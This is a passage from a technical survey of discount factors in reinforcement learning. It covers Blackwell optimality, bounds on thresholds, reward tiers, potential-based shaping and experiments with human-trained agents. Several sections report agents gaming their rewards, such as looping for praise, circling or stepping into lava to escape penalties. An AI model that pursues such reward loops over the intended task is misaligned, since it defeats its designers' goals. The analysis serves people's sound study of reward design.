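where I is the identity matrix. This is a system of linear equations. Cramer's rule gives each entry of v as one determinant divided by another, and both determinants are polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' returns is then also a ratio of polynomials. It is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many values of γ. With n states, the polynomial in the numerator has degree at most 2n−1, which limits the number of swaps for any one starting state. In the simplest example, staying minus finishing immediately is r/(1−γ) − R = [r − R(1−γ)]/(1−γ), and the numerator is zero only at γ = 1 − r/R.

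The second step is to find, for each pair of policies and each starting state, the largest γ below 1 at which the two returns are equal, leaving out pairs whose returns are always equal. It is enough to consider policies that always choose the same action in the same state, so a finite task has finitely many such pairs. One of these values is therefore the largest, and it is below 1. No pair changes order above it, so a policy that is optimal at one discount factor in this range is optimal at all of them, which makes it Blackwell-optimal.

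The proof fails without the finiteness condition. Hutter's one-time reward is worth (k−1)/k at step k, so the task has infinitely many states because the reward depends on how long the agent has waited. With discounting, waiting one more step is better as long as k is less than 1/√(1−γ). The agent should claim the reward at about step 10 when γ = 0.99 and at about step 100 when γ = 0.9999. The best time to claim keeps getting later as γ approaches 1, so no plan is optimal for all discount factors close to 1.

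### The Blackwell discount factor

Blackwell's definition gives each Blackwell-optimal policy its own threshold, the discount factor above which that policy stays optimal. Solving the task at a γ above this threshold can still produce a policy that isn't Blackwell-optimal, because another policy may be equally good at that γ but worse at a higher one. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* therefore defines the Blackwell discount factor as the smallest value above which every discount-optimal policy is also Blackwell-optimal.

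The paper's example has three options. The first gives a reward of 1 immediately, the second is worth 6γ − 8γ², and the third is worth (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². The second option beats the first when γ is between 1/4 and 1/2. The third never beats the first, but ties with it at γ = 3/4, where its value peaks at 1. The first option is the only Blackwell-optimal one, and it is optimal whenever γ is at least 1/2. The Blackwell discount factor is still 3/4, because an algorithm that solves the task at that value could return the third option.

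Exact ties of this kind occur only at isolated values of γ, so a designer is unlikely to pick one by chance. Near-ties cover a much wider range. Between γ = 0.7 and γ = 0.8, the third option is worth at least 0.995, so an agent whose estimates are off by half a percent could choose it.

Suppose an agent can either stay for r per step or finish immediately for R, where R is larger than r. The Blackwell-optimal policy is to stay, and the Blackwell discount factor is the crossover, 1 − r/R. An agent with a discount factor above this threshold will therefore stay, which is the behaviour the designer wants to avoid. Blackwell optimality describes the preferences of an extremely patient agent, and its definition does not refer to the designer's intended task.

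The same example shows why the number of states alone cannot limit how close to 1 the Blackwell discount factor gets. With R = 100, the threshold is 0.99 for r = 1, 0.9999 for r = 0.01 and 0.99999999 for r = 0.000001, yet the task always has just two states, one where the agent chooses and one where everything has stopped. A general bound therefore needs a limit on how small a positive reward can be relative to the largest one. Requiring rewards to be whole numbers no larger than W provides this limit, because the smallest positive reward is then 1 and the threshold in this example cannot exceed 1 − 1/W. Probabilities need a similar limit. If a side reward of 1 appears with probability p at each step, the threshold is 1 − p/R, which tends to 1 as p shrinks.

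### Bounds on the threshold

*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* bounds how close the last crossover can be to γ = 1 in any finite task with rational rewards and probabilities. The last crossover is a root of one of the polynomials from the existence proof, and γ = 1 is always another root. If a polynomial has whole-number coefficients, its degree and the size of its coefficients determine a minimum distance between any two different roots. This distance can be extremely small. For the two-state example with r = 1 and R = 100, the bound allows an effective horizon 1/(1−γ) of about 2.5 × 10¹³ steps at the threshold, while the true figure is 100.

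Allamigeon and colleagues obtain much smaller figures by comparing only policies that differ in a single state, which gives polynomials of lower degree with smaller coefficients. They state their results using the interest rate ρ = (1−γ)/γ, and 1/ρ is one less than the effective horizon. Their general bound gives a horizon of 1,201 steps for the two-state example, about 12 times the true figure.

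Their bounds depend on the number of states n, the largest absolute reward W (with all rewards whole numbers) and the common denominator M of the transition probabilities. M is 1 for a deterministic task and at least 1,000 for a task with a 1-in-1,000 chance event. The table shows how large 1/ρ can be at the threshold. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down.

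| Type of task | What holds above the threshold | 1/ρ is at most | Example with n = 10, W = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, n ≥ 5 | Every optimal policy has the best average reward | 4W·C(n+1, 3) | 66,000 |
| Deterministic | Every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal | 4W·C(n+1, ⌊(n+1)/2⌋) | 184,800 |
| Stochastic | Every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal | 4W·Mⁿ⁻¹·C(n+1, ⌊(n+1)/2⌋) | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ if M = 10 |

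The second row is the general bound with M = 1. For deterministic tasks with many states, Allamigeon and colleagues have a better bound that grows roughly like e^(c√n·log n) for a fixed W, but they don't give the constant c, so the bound can't be calculated for a particular task. All the bounds also hold for two-player games in which each state belongs to one of the players.

For stochastic tasks, the general bound leaves little room for improvement. Allamigeon and colleagues construct a task in which an agent can do nothing or accept a penalty of 2W−1 for each attempt to reach a state that gives 1 per step forever. An attempt succeeds only if n−1 chance events in a row go well, each with probability 1/M, and any failure sends the agent back to the start, so success takes Mⁿ⁻¹ attempts on average. Trying is worthwhile only if the eventual stream of rewards outweighs the accumulated penalties,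 which requires 1/ρ to be about (2W−1)Mⁿ⁻¹. With ten states, M = 10 and W = 1, this is about a billion steps. It falls short of the general bound only by the factor C(n+1, ⌊(n+1)/2⌋) and a small constant.

The gap between the lower and upper bounds is wider for deterministic tasks. The hardest known examples require 1/ρ to grow like W·e^(c(n·log n)^(1/3)), well below the upper bound, and closing the gap remains an open problem. If the goal is restricted to average reward, the upper bound grows only with the cube of n. In stochastic tasks, however, even the average-reward threshold can get exponentially close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues cite a 2013 construction by Endre Boros and colleagues in which this occurs even though chance affects the outcome in only one state.

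These results give a designer little help in choosing γ. For a deterministic task with 100 states and rewards up to 100, the average-reward bound gives a horizon of about 67 million steps, and the general Blackwell bound gives about 8 × 10³¹. Some methods that learn from experience need a number of samples proportional to the cube of the horizon, which is about 3 × 10²³ for the shorter horizon. Linear programming scales better if the designer knows every reward and probability, because its running time grows with the number of digits needed to write γ rather than with the horizon. More data can make the bound worse if the designer estimates probabilities as observed frequencies, because a larger sample usually increases M even though the environment hasn't changed.

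Actual thresholds can be much lower than these worst cases. In a small grid-navigation task, Dewanto and Gallagher found a threshold of about 0.83. Their learning algorithm converged more slowly at higher discount factors and converged to worse policies at lower ones. But across three families of environments, the threshold varied in no simple way with the number of states and the rewards, so a value measured in one environment may not suit another.

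The bounds give discount factors high enough to settle the long-run ranking. But if finishing the task ends the recurring reward, the designer needs γ to be low enough for the task reward to outweigh the recurring one. Finding such a γ requires knowing r, which no bound based on the number of states and the largest reward can supply.

### Long tasks and limited precision

*Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019) studies tasks in which a small reward near the start distracts the agent from a distant goal. The agent can stay where it is for a reward of r per step, with r far below 1, or walk H steps without reward to a place that gives 1 per step forever. Walking is better when γᴴ > r, so γ must be above r^(1/H). With r = 0.01, this threshold is 0.955 for a walk of 100 steps, 0.9954 for 1,000 steps and 0.99954 for 10,000. No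 discount factor below 1 is high enough for walks of every length.

Here the distant reward recurs, and its gain of 1 is higher than the gain of r from staying, so raising γ always helps. If the goal gave its reward only once and ended the episode, a high enough γ would make the agent stay. A designer therefore has to know whether the distant reward recurs before raising γ.

Denis calls a discount factor "myopic" if it is below the Blackwell threshold, and argues that people apply this standard when they call an agent short-sighted. The standard suits his own example, where hardly anyone would defend staying, but it fits a one-time task badly. With r = 1 and an immediate task reward of 100, the agent finishes the task only when γ is below 0.99, so every discount factor at which it finishes counts as myopic.

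Even with a discount factor above the threshold, an agent may choose the wrong policy if its estimates are slightly off. For r = 0.01 and a walk of 1,000 steps, γ = 0.9955 is just above the threshold. Staying is then worth 2.22 and walking 2.44, while the largest possible return from any state is 222. An algorithm that only guarantees values accurate to within 1 percent of that maximum could return either policy, although staying earns a hundredth of the best average reward. Denis notes more generally that a policy whose value is close to that of a Blackwell-optimal policy may not have the best average reward.

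A larger γ would widen this difference, but γ can also be too close to 1 for the computer's arithmetic. Dewanto and Gallagher argue that at a very high γ the calculation reproduces the gain or the bias so closely that it loses the smaller terms that break ties. The earlier example of a trip that earns 9 and misses nine payments of 1 shows how small the difference can become. At γ = 0.99, staying is better by 0.43, which is easy to detect next to a total of 100. At γ = 0.999999, staying is better by only 0.000045, and the total is about a million. Single-precision numbers, which are common in machine learning, are 0.0625 apart at that size, so the two returns can round to the same number.

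Dewanto and Gallagher conclude that a practical γ has both a lower and an upper limit, and that the upper limit depends on the implementation. In a hard task, there may be no usable γ between the two limits. Double-precision arithmetic has no number between about 1 − 10⁻¹⁶ and 1, so it would round a discount factor of 1 − 10⁻³² to exactly 1.

### Average reward as the objective for continuing tasks

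If the designer cares about performance over an unlimited run, they can drop the discount factor and maximize average reward directly. Dewanto and Gallagher argue for this in tasks where every policy keeps returning to every state. In such tasks no reward is one-time, and a policy with the best gain is Blackwell-optimal, so the designer doesn't have to search for a threshold discount factor or use a long effective horizon. The gain is also the same from every starting state, so the agent has a single number to estimate, which may speed up learning. Researchers usually report the total reward over runs of fixed length, which is closer to the average reward than to a discounted return.

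The main objection to average reward is that it leaves out everything transient. A delivery robot that damages itself once a year, or takes a month to reach its best routine, has the same gain as one that does neither, provided the damage eventually stops. Comparing biases among policies with equal gains accounts for these differences. It doesn't help when finishing a task ends a recurring reward, because the gains then differ and the policies are ranked by gain alone.

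Average reward can also jump when a policy changes only slightly, as *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* points out. Suppose an agent collects 1 per step in a loop, but at each step has a 1-in-10,000 chance of leaving for a state with no reward and no way back. It will leave sooner or later, so its average reward is 0. If it had no chance of leaving, its average reward would be 1. Removing that chance raises the discounted return at γ = 0.99 only from 99 to 100. The jump in average reward is a problem for methods that improve a policy through small adjustments, because they rely on small changes having small effects. An agent that explores by acting at random will usually have some chance of leaving, so its average reward will be 0.

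Finally, algorithms for average reward often need assumptions about how the states connect. Without discounting, updating the values no longer shrinks errors by a fixed factor, and basic value iteration may fail to converge. A common remedy is to assume that the task is unichain, meaning that each policy eventually leads the agent into a single group of recurring states, wherever it starts. Checking this assumption is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every large task, even with a complete model. Linear programming can find a policy with the best average reward without the assumption, but it needs a complete model.

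The choice between looping and finishing violates the unichain assumption. Under a policy of staying in the loop, an agent that starts there never leaves, and an agent that starts in the final state never leaves that state, so the policy has two separate groups of recurring states. In this example, restarting the agent after it finishes restores the assumption, because the final state then leads back to the start. Dewanto and Gallagher recommend modelling episodic tasks this way. Restarting also makes the task reward recur, so it counts toward the gain.

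## Choosing reward sizes so that the task wins

A designer who cannot change γ can still change the rewards. If finishing the task ends all side rewards and none exceeds r per step, then by the crossover formula the task reward must be above r/(1−γ) for an agent that keeps collecting r while it works on the task. It must be higher still if the agent has to give up r to do that work.

### Tiered Reward

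Zhou and colleagues extend this bound to tasks that can end badly as well as well. They sort states into three tiers: obstacles such as lava, goals, and a background tier for everything else. Reaching an obstacle or a goal ends the episode. Each tier has its own reward, and the rewards must satisfy

r_obstacle < r_background/(1−γ) < r_goal.

The middle term is the return from wandering in the background forever. The inequality on the right makes reaching a goal better than wandering, and the one on the left stops the agent from ending the episode on purpose to escape a penalty. With a penalty of 1 per step at γ = 0.99, the middle term is −100, so the reward for entering lava has to be below −100. If the lava penalty is 50 and the goal is worth 0, an agent next to the lava and 70 or more steps from the goal gets a higher return by stepping into the lava.

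When chance affects the outcome, a faster route may also be riskier. Zhou and colleagues compare policies without specifying how much risk is worth taking. One policy dominates another if, for every number of steps t, it is at least as likely to have reached a goal by step t and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, and if it does strictly better on one of these measures for some t. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it. They prove that a reward satisfying the inequality always leads to a Pareto-optimal policy.

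The proof looks at what happens when the agent reaches the goal one step later. Reaching it at step t gives a return of

f(t) = r_background(1−γᵗ)/(1−γ) + γᵗr_goal,

and a delay of one step changes this by

f(t+1) − f(t) = γᵗ(1−γ)[r_background/(1−γ) − r_goal].

The bracket is negative, so reaching a goal later is always worth less. The same calculation with r_obstacle shows that hitting an obstacle later is always worth more. Therefore, no policy can dominate the optimal one, because a policy that did would have a higher return.

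But Pareto-optimality is a weak guarantee. Suppose the background reward is 0, the goal is worth 0.5 and lava −1, and the only route to the goal ends in lava 40 percent of the time. Heading for the goal has a negative expected return, so the best policy is to stay put forever. No other policy dominates this one, because an agent that stays put never touches lava. The inequality ensures that side rewards don't keep the agent from the task, but the agent may still refuse a task because it is risky.

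Ranking lava below background and background below the goal is not enough to make the task win. Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of rewards in that order for a small textbook grid at γ = 0.9, and 90.5 percent led to dominated policies. One set that failed gives −1 for lava, −0.9 for background and 0 for the goal. With these rewards, wandering forever is worth −9, while stepping into lava ends the episode with a reward of −1. If moves always succeed, an agent next to the lava and three or more steps from the goal gets a higher return by stepping in than by walking to the goal.

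The 90.5 percent figure depends on the grid and the range of the random draws, so it is not a general failure rate. The inequality is also stricter than necessary. Rewards of −1 for lava, −0.1 for background and 1 for the goal make the middle term exactly −1, which narrowly violates the inequality, but the resulting policy was still Pareto-optimal.

### More tiers and larger ranges

A task with subgoals can have more tiers. For k tiers, numbered from worst to best, the rule is

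r₁ < r₂/(1−γ) < r₃/(1−γ)² < … < rₖ/(1−γ)ᵏ⁻¹ ≤ 0.

A single step in one tier must be worse than staying in the next tier up forever. This gives the agent a reason to climb as fast as it can and not slip back. Zhou and colleagues set the top tier's reward to 0 and calculate each lower tier's reward by dividing the one above by 1−γ and then subtracting a small constant, which is 5 in the table.

| Tier | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
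|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (goal) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| 3 | −15 | −55 | −505 |
| 2 | −35 | −555 | −50,505 |
| 1 | −75 | −5,555 | −5,050,505 |

At γ = 0.99, each penalty is at least 100 times the next smaller one. With nine tiers, the lowest reward would be about −5 × 10¹⁴.

Such ranges make neural network training unstable, so practitioners usually scale or clip rewards. Zhou and colleagues scaled their rewards to lie between −1 and 0. Scaling leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but with five tiers at γ = 0.99 the reward for tier 4 becomes about −0.000001, and with nine tiers the reward for the tier just below the goal becomes about −10⁻¹⁴. Rewards this small have almost the same effect on a network's training as zero, so Zhou and colleagues lowered γ to 0.5 for their experiments with image inputs, which gives an effective horizon of only two steps.

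At that setting, Zhou and colleagues' agents learned three grid-navigation tasks faster than agents with a plain penalty of 1 per step. Adding tiers sped up learning in two of the tasks. In the third, which has four connected rooms, five tiers worked best and adding more slowed learning. Zhou and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the scaling, but that fits γ = 0.99 better than the value they used. At γ = 0.5, the smallest penalty among nine tiers is still 0.0039 after scaling, so something else may have caused the slowdown.

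### Paying for change rather than for holding

A designer can reward the agent for reaching a better state and penalize it for leaving, instead of making the task reward large enough to outweigh a stream of side rewards. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides about the paper that introduced this method, illustrates the need for it with a bicycle that moves along a row of positions towards a goal worth 100. Each move that doesn't reach the goal gives −1. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so going back and forth earns 1 every two moves. Without discounting, doing this forever beats any finite goal reward. With discounting, it beats the goal reward of 100 when γ is above about 0.995, because it averages half a point per move.

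Klassen quotes a 1998 paper in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm met this problem in practice. They rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. In the small example, a penalty of 3 for each move backwards fixes the problem because a round trip then has a total reward of −2.

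The general form comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as a measure of how close it is to the goal. For each move from s to s′, the agent receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a run of T steps, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

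Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel. The last term is zero if the designer sets the potential of every final state to 0, and it shrinks to zero if the run never ends and the potentials are bounded. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, which is fixed before the agent acts. The returns of all policies from a given start therefore change by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of extra reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policies if the designer knows nothing about how the task works.

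*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts potential-based rewards with directly rewarding the current level of a measure. Suppose the measure rises from 0 to 1 and the agent then holds it there forever, with γ = 0.99. A direct reward of 1 per step has a discounted total of 100. The potential-based reward is 0.99 for the rise and −0.01 for each step after it, so its discounted total is zero.

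Potential-based rewards preserve the ranking of policies, so adding one can't fix a task in which looping already yields a higher return than finishing. The designer has to replace the side reward with a potential-based reward that gives the same guidance.

### Why the shaping term needs the same γ

If the extra reward uses a different factor γ′, it splits into two parts:

γ′Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ′−γ)Φ(s′).

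The bracketed terms cancel over a run, as before. The remaining term is a recurring reward proportional to the potential of the agent's current state.

Suppose γ = 0.99 and the agent is in a state with potential 50, one move from a goal worth 40. The goal's potential is 0, so finishing gives 40 − 50 = −10. If the extra reward is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), waiting gives −0.5 per step, or a discounted total of −50 if the agent waits forever. Finishing is better by 40, the same margin as without the extra rewards. If the designer omits γ and uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s), waiting gives 0 and beats finishing by 10.

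*When LLM Reward Design Fails (2026)* describes rewards written by language models that still don't enforce this discount correction and so carry no guarantee. It warns that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer runs or delay the end of a task. A milestone bonus that the agent can collect only once avoids this build-up, though it may still change which route is best.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning (2026)* points out that even a correct potential can give positive rewards for individual steps of a loop. With a potential of −1 and γ = 0.99, the agent receives 0.01 for each step it stands still. The discounted total of these shaping rewards is the same for every policy, so none gains an advantage, but a learning algorithm may still respond to the individual rewards. Zhou and colleagues saw this when they used their tiers as a potential in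 a grid where the agent had to collect four flags. The agent received a positive reward for staying within a tier, which weakened its incentive to try new actions. Learning took orders of magnitude longer than with a plain step penalty.

### Shaping in practice

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested both kinds of bonus at γ = 0.99. Their agents saw only a small area around them and had to find the single gap in a line of wall or lava within 324 steps. One bonus rewarded each move closer to the goal but did not penalize moves away. None of the 20 agents trained with it learned the task, and their final policies looped in almost every episode. With the same view and no bonus, 19 of 20 learned it. A round trip between two cells takes six actions, including turns. By the paper's calculation, moving back and forth this way under the bonus is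 worth about 2.0, roughly as much as reaching the goal.

Correct potentials worked better, but not reliably. On the lava task, a potential based on the shortest path raised the average success rate over training from 0.56 to 0.84. One based on straight-line distance gave no clear benefit and raised the share of early training episodes that ended in lava from 0.225 to 0.533. When every final state has a potential of 0, a step into lava can earn more immediately than a step towards the goal. The discounted totals are equal, but an agent early in training can't yet estimate them accurately.

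On the wall task with a smaller view, 3 of 10 agents with the shortest-path potential looped until time ran out and never learned. In these runs, an episode that timed out collected about 2.5 to 2.8 undiscounted points, and one that reached the goal collected 2.1. The potentials cancel only in the discounted sum, so the undiscounted sum includes a small reward for every extra step. This reward may not explain the failures, because 2 of 10 agents still failed when Khabibullaev and Dandekar shifted the potential to turn it into a penalty. All ten agents without shaping learned, and the cause of the failures remains unknown.

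### Multiplying a recurring reward by 1−γ

A designer can also cancel the effect of the horizon by multiplying the recurring reward by 1−γ. A reward of r(1−γ) per step is worth r in total if it never stops, whatever the value of γ. If the agent has to give it up to reach a task reward R that is d steps away, going is better when γᵈR > r. As long as R > r, every γ between some threshold and 1 then favours the task. With r = 1, R = 100 and d = 99, that threshold is about 0.955, whereas no discount factor favours the task if the agent receives the full r at every step.

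The factor 1−γ must apply only to the recurring reward r, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged. Multiplying r by 1−γ has the same effect on the ranking as dividing the task reward R by 1−γ, but it avoids very large rewards. However, at γ = 0.999 it reduces r to a thousandth of its original size, which may be too small to guide learning.

In research on side effects, for example, an agent should reach a goal without doing things like pushing a crate into a corner from which it can't be retrieved. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, added a penalty for actions that change the agent's ability to pursue other, randomly generated goals. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode. Ending the episode also removed the agent's ability to pursue anything else, so with a penalty weight of λ, finishing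 was worth 1−λ, or 0.33 at the default weight of 0.67. The agent never finished when λ was above 1, and it caused side effects when λ was too small.

In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) changed this set-up so that the episode continued after the agent reached the goal. The agent could collect the goal reward at many steps, while the penalty for getting there stayed the same. To offset this, they multiplied the goal reward by 1−γ. With their γ of 0.996, the agent received 0.004 per step instead of 1, so staying at the goal forever was worth 1, the same as the one-time reward.

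However, their episodes lasted only 20 steps. If the learning algorithm ignores rewards after the cut-off, even an agent that spends the whole episode at the goal earns only about 0.077. For an episode of N steps, the factor that makes the full stream worth r is (1−γ)/(1−γᴺ), or about 1/19 here. Turner and colleagues did not compare agents with and without the factor, so their experiments illustrate the method without measuring its effect.

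### Survival bonuses and the sign of the reward

In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained a simulated two-legged walker at γ = 0.99 with a bonus of 0, 1 or 5 for every step on which it had not fallen. When they scored all the agents without the bonus, those trained with a bonus of 1 did far better than the others. Agents trained without a bonus tended to fall forward, and those trained with a bonus of 5 balanced on the spot and never walked.

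An agent that walks without falling collects the bonus too, so a large bonus doesn't make standing still better than perfect walking. It makes falling more costly. Suppose walking earns an extra v per step but carries a probability p of falling, which ends the episode. With a bonus of b, walking is better than standing only if

v > bγp/(1−γ).

At γ = 0.99 and a 1 percent chance of falling, v must exceed 0.99 when the bonus is 1 and 4.95 when it is 5. An agent early in training falls often, so a high bonus can teach it to stand still before it has learned to walk well. The bonus that worked best was also the simulator's default, and only three values were tested, so the experiment doesn't show at what size the bonus becomes harmful.

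Jena and colleagues trained imitation learning agents on five small grid tasks, varying the sign of the discriminator's reward. In Empty and DoorKey, the episode ends early only if the agent reaches the goal. In the other three, a mistake such as opening the wrong door or stepping into lava can also end it early. The table gives the percentage of test runs in which the agent completed the task.

| Reward at each step | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
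|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, always positive | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learned, always negative | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| Constant and negative | 100 | 25 | 38 | 0 | 65 |
| Learned, positive or negative | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |

With always-positive rewards, episodes ran to the time limit in every task. Agents trained with the constant negative reward solved Empty every time, even though that reward contained no information about the expert, because reaching the goal was the only way to stop the penalties. In GoToDoor, they went to the nearest of four doors, and their success rate was not far above the 25 percent expected by chance. Ending at a wrong door was worth 0, which is better than a long run of penalties. The left side of the Tiered Reward inequality prevents this failure.

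Success in the first two tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned from the expert. A test needs at least one wrong way to end the episode. Both experiments are fairly old and used small simulated tasks, but newer experiments still seem to run into the problem. All 20 agents failed in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's 2026 test, where the bonus was also never negative.

### When the largest side reward is unknown

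To choose a task reward that outweighs the side rewards, the designer needs an upper limit on what the agent can earn from them per step. At γ = 0.99, the task reward must be more than 100 times that limit, and the multiple grows without bound as γ approaches 1. A designer who doesn't know the limit can impose one by capping side rewards, but the cap must not apply to the task reward. Clipping every reward to between −1 and 1 would reduce a task reward of 100 to 1, and side rewards could then outweigh it.

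Learned rewards are harder to bound. The always-positive reward in Jena and colleagues' experiments is −log(1−D), where D is the discriminator's estimated probability that an action came from the expert. This reward grows without limit as D approaches 1, so in practice programmers keep 1−D from falling below a small number ε. With ε = 0.001, the reward is at most 6.9 per step, and a separate reward for finishing would have to exceed about 691 at γ = 0.99. A finishing reward works only if the program can detect that the agent has finished.

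The reward that did best in their table, log D − log(1−D), is unbounded above and below. Jena and colleagues show that looping is not worthwhile at any γ if the discriminator is ideal and penalizes every action the expert would not take. But a real discriminator may misclassify the actions in a loop. If it gives each of them a probability of 0.6, the agent receives about 0.41 per step, for a discounted total of about 41 at γ = 0.99. The reward for the finishing step alone would match that total only if the discriminator gave the step a probability within about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ of 1.

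## Experiments that keep the reward fixed and vary the horizon

The crossover formula implies that raising γ can turn an agent away from its goal even if every reward stays the same. Knox and Stone tested this in 2012 by having people watch an agent and press one key to reward it or another to punish it.

People tend to reward more than they punish. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, 16 of 18 trainers did so even in the first quarter of training, when the agent usually performs worst. Knox and Stone checked 46 more trainers, eight of whom had Tetris agents that could not clear even ten lines a game. Forty-five of the trainers gave more reward than punishment in total, and the other gave equal amounts.

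When feedback is mostly positive, some loop probably has a total reward above zero, such as walking in a circle and collecting praise on half the steps. At γ = 1, no finite goal reward can outweigh such a loop. A trainer can hardly compensate by making the goal reward larger, because the same key delivers both the goal reward and the praise for every ordinary step. The 2012 paper misprints the value of its example loop at γ = 0.99 as 100 instead of 50.

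Earlier projects that used human feedback had all discounted more heavily than usual. Most used a γ between 0.7 and 0.9, and TAMER, a method Knox had developed with Stone, used 0. One project used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so its horizon was half a second. Nobody had pointed out this pattern before, and positive circuits would explain it.

### Raising γ on fixed reward models

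TAMER fits a model that predicts how much reward a trainer would give for each action in each state. Knox and Stone took 19 such models from an earlier experiment with mountain car, a task in which a simulated car has to drive back and forth across two hills to reach the top of one. They left the models unchanged and trained new agents on them at 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. Each agent trained for 4,000 episodes of at most 400 steps.

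At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible result, in which the car didn't reach the top before time ran out. At γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. The researchers watched five of the agents trained at γ = 1, and all five were moving in a loop.

Agents earned more reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0 in every model. In 16 of the 19 models, every discount factor with the worst possible result also earned more reward than any discount factor with a better result, and the three exceptions were small. Agents that had failed to learn would have collected less reward, so these agents were succeeding at the wrong objective. At γ = 1, they also tended to perform well at first and then deteriorate quickly, as expected if they needed time to find the loop.

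This experiment has two weaknesses. The trainers had been teaching agents with γ = 0, and people may give different feedback to an agent that responds differently. Also, at discount factors between 0 and 1, the learning algorithm may not have found the policy with the highest return, so the value of γ at which performance collapsed is less reliable than the results at γ = 0 and γ = 1.

### Forty-two live trainers

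In a second experiment, each trainer taught an agent that already used the discount factor under test. Knox and Stone recruited people online to train a simulated robot on a grid of 30 squares, where the shortest route to the goal took 19 moves. Training stopped once the robot reached the goal five times or took 300 steps. The robot's program knew the layout and recalculated the value of every square about 40 times between moves. This kept its behaviour close to optimal for the feedback so far, so slow learning was unlikely to explain poor results.

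| γ | Trainers | Robots that reached the goal five times | p-value against γ = 0 | Reward models with a positive circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | – | 10 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 7 | 0.4444 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 0.0325 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 7 | – | – | 5 |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 0.0006 | 5 |

The p-values come from Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least this large if γ had no effect. The success counts are calculated from those p-values and the group sizes. Performance fell as γ rose, and the drops from γ = 0 to γ = 0.9 and from γ = 0 to γ = 1 are statistically significant. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 is due to a single robot.

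After training, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one positive circuit. An agent that maximized reward from any of these 35 models at γ = 1 would never go to the goal. The 35 include all ten models from the γ = 0 group, so the feedback that successfully trained every robot at γ = 0 would have kept a robot at γ = 1 from reaching the goal.

Trainers seem to have adapted their feedback to the robot they were training. At γ = 0 all of them gave mostly positive feedback, while at 0.99 and 1 most gave mostly negative feedback. One trainer in the 0.9 group wrote that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked. Within each group, every robot that never reached the goal had received a higher ratio of reward to punishment than any robot that did. But half of the trainers who punished more often than they rewarded still created a positive circuit.

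### Letting the goal lead back to the start

A far-sighted agent avoids the goal because reaching it ends the praise. In 2013 Knox and Stone, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, removed this incentive by turning the grid into a continuing task. When the agent reached the goal, it moved to the start square and carried on, and it counted the rewards of later rounds as consequences of finishing the current one.

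Suppose a trainer gives a reward of 1 for every correct move on the 19-move route, and the robot can find a loop that averages 0.5 per move. At γ = 0.99, the loop is worth 50. If the task ends at the goal, the route is worth about 17. If the goal leads back to the start, the robot can collect 1 on every move indefinitely, which is worth 100.

A generous trainer in effect adds a constant c to every reward. In a continuing task, this raises the return of every policy by c/(1−γ), so their ranking stays the same. In a task that ends after T steps, it raises the return by c(1−γᵀ)/(1−γ), which is larger for policies that take longer to finish.

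The results fit this explanation. With 107 new trainers, robots at γ = 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 did about equally well, and those at 0.99 had the highest success rate. High γ was no longer linked to failure below γ = 1. Robots at γ = 1 did worse, though the difference from 0.99 narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). A drop there is unsurprising because undiscounted returns in a continuing task can be infinite.

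Making all feedback negative would also prevent positive circuits, but Knox and Stone (2014) reject this in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* because trainers could no longer mark some endings as failures.

### What far-sighted agents gained

If robots trained with γ = 0 and γ = 0.99 reach the goal equally often, a designer might as well use γ = 0, which makes the computation far easier because the agent only has to predict the next reward. Knox and Stone therefore tested what else the successfully trained robots had learned.

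They first placed each robot on ten squares away from its usual route. Of the 19 successful robots trained at γ = 0.99, 18 reached the goal within 100 steps from all ten squares, and success was less common at lower discount factors. Some robots may have visited more of these squares during training, which could account for part of the difference.

They then blocked the usual route two squares before the goal. At γ = 0.99, 9 of 19 robots found another way, compared with 1 of 14 at γ = 0.9, 1 of 12 at γ = 1 and none at lower values. A robot with γ = 0 has learned only which move the trainer likes on each square, which is little help when that move is blocked. A far-sighted robot can calculate that another route leads to the same rewards.

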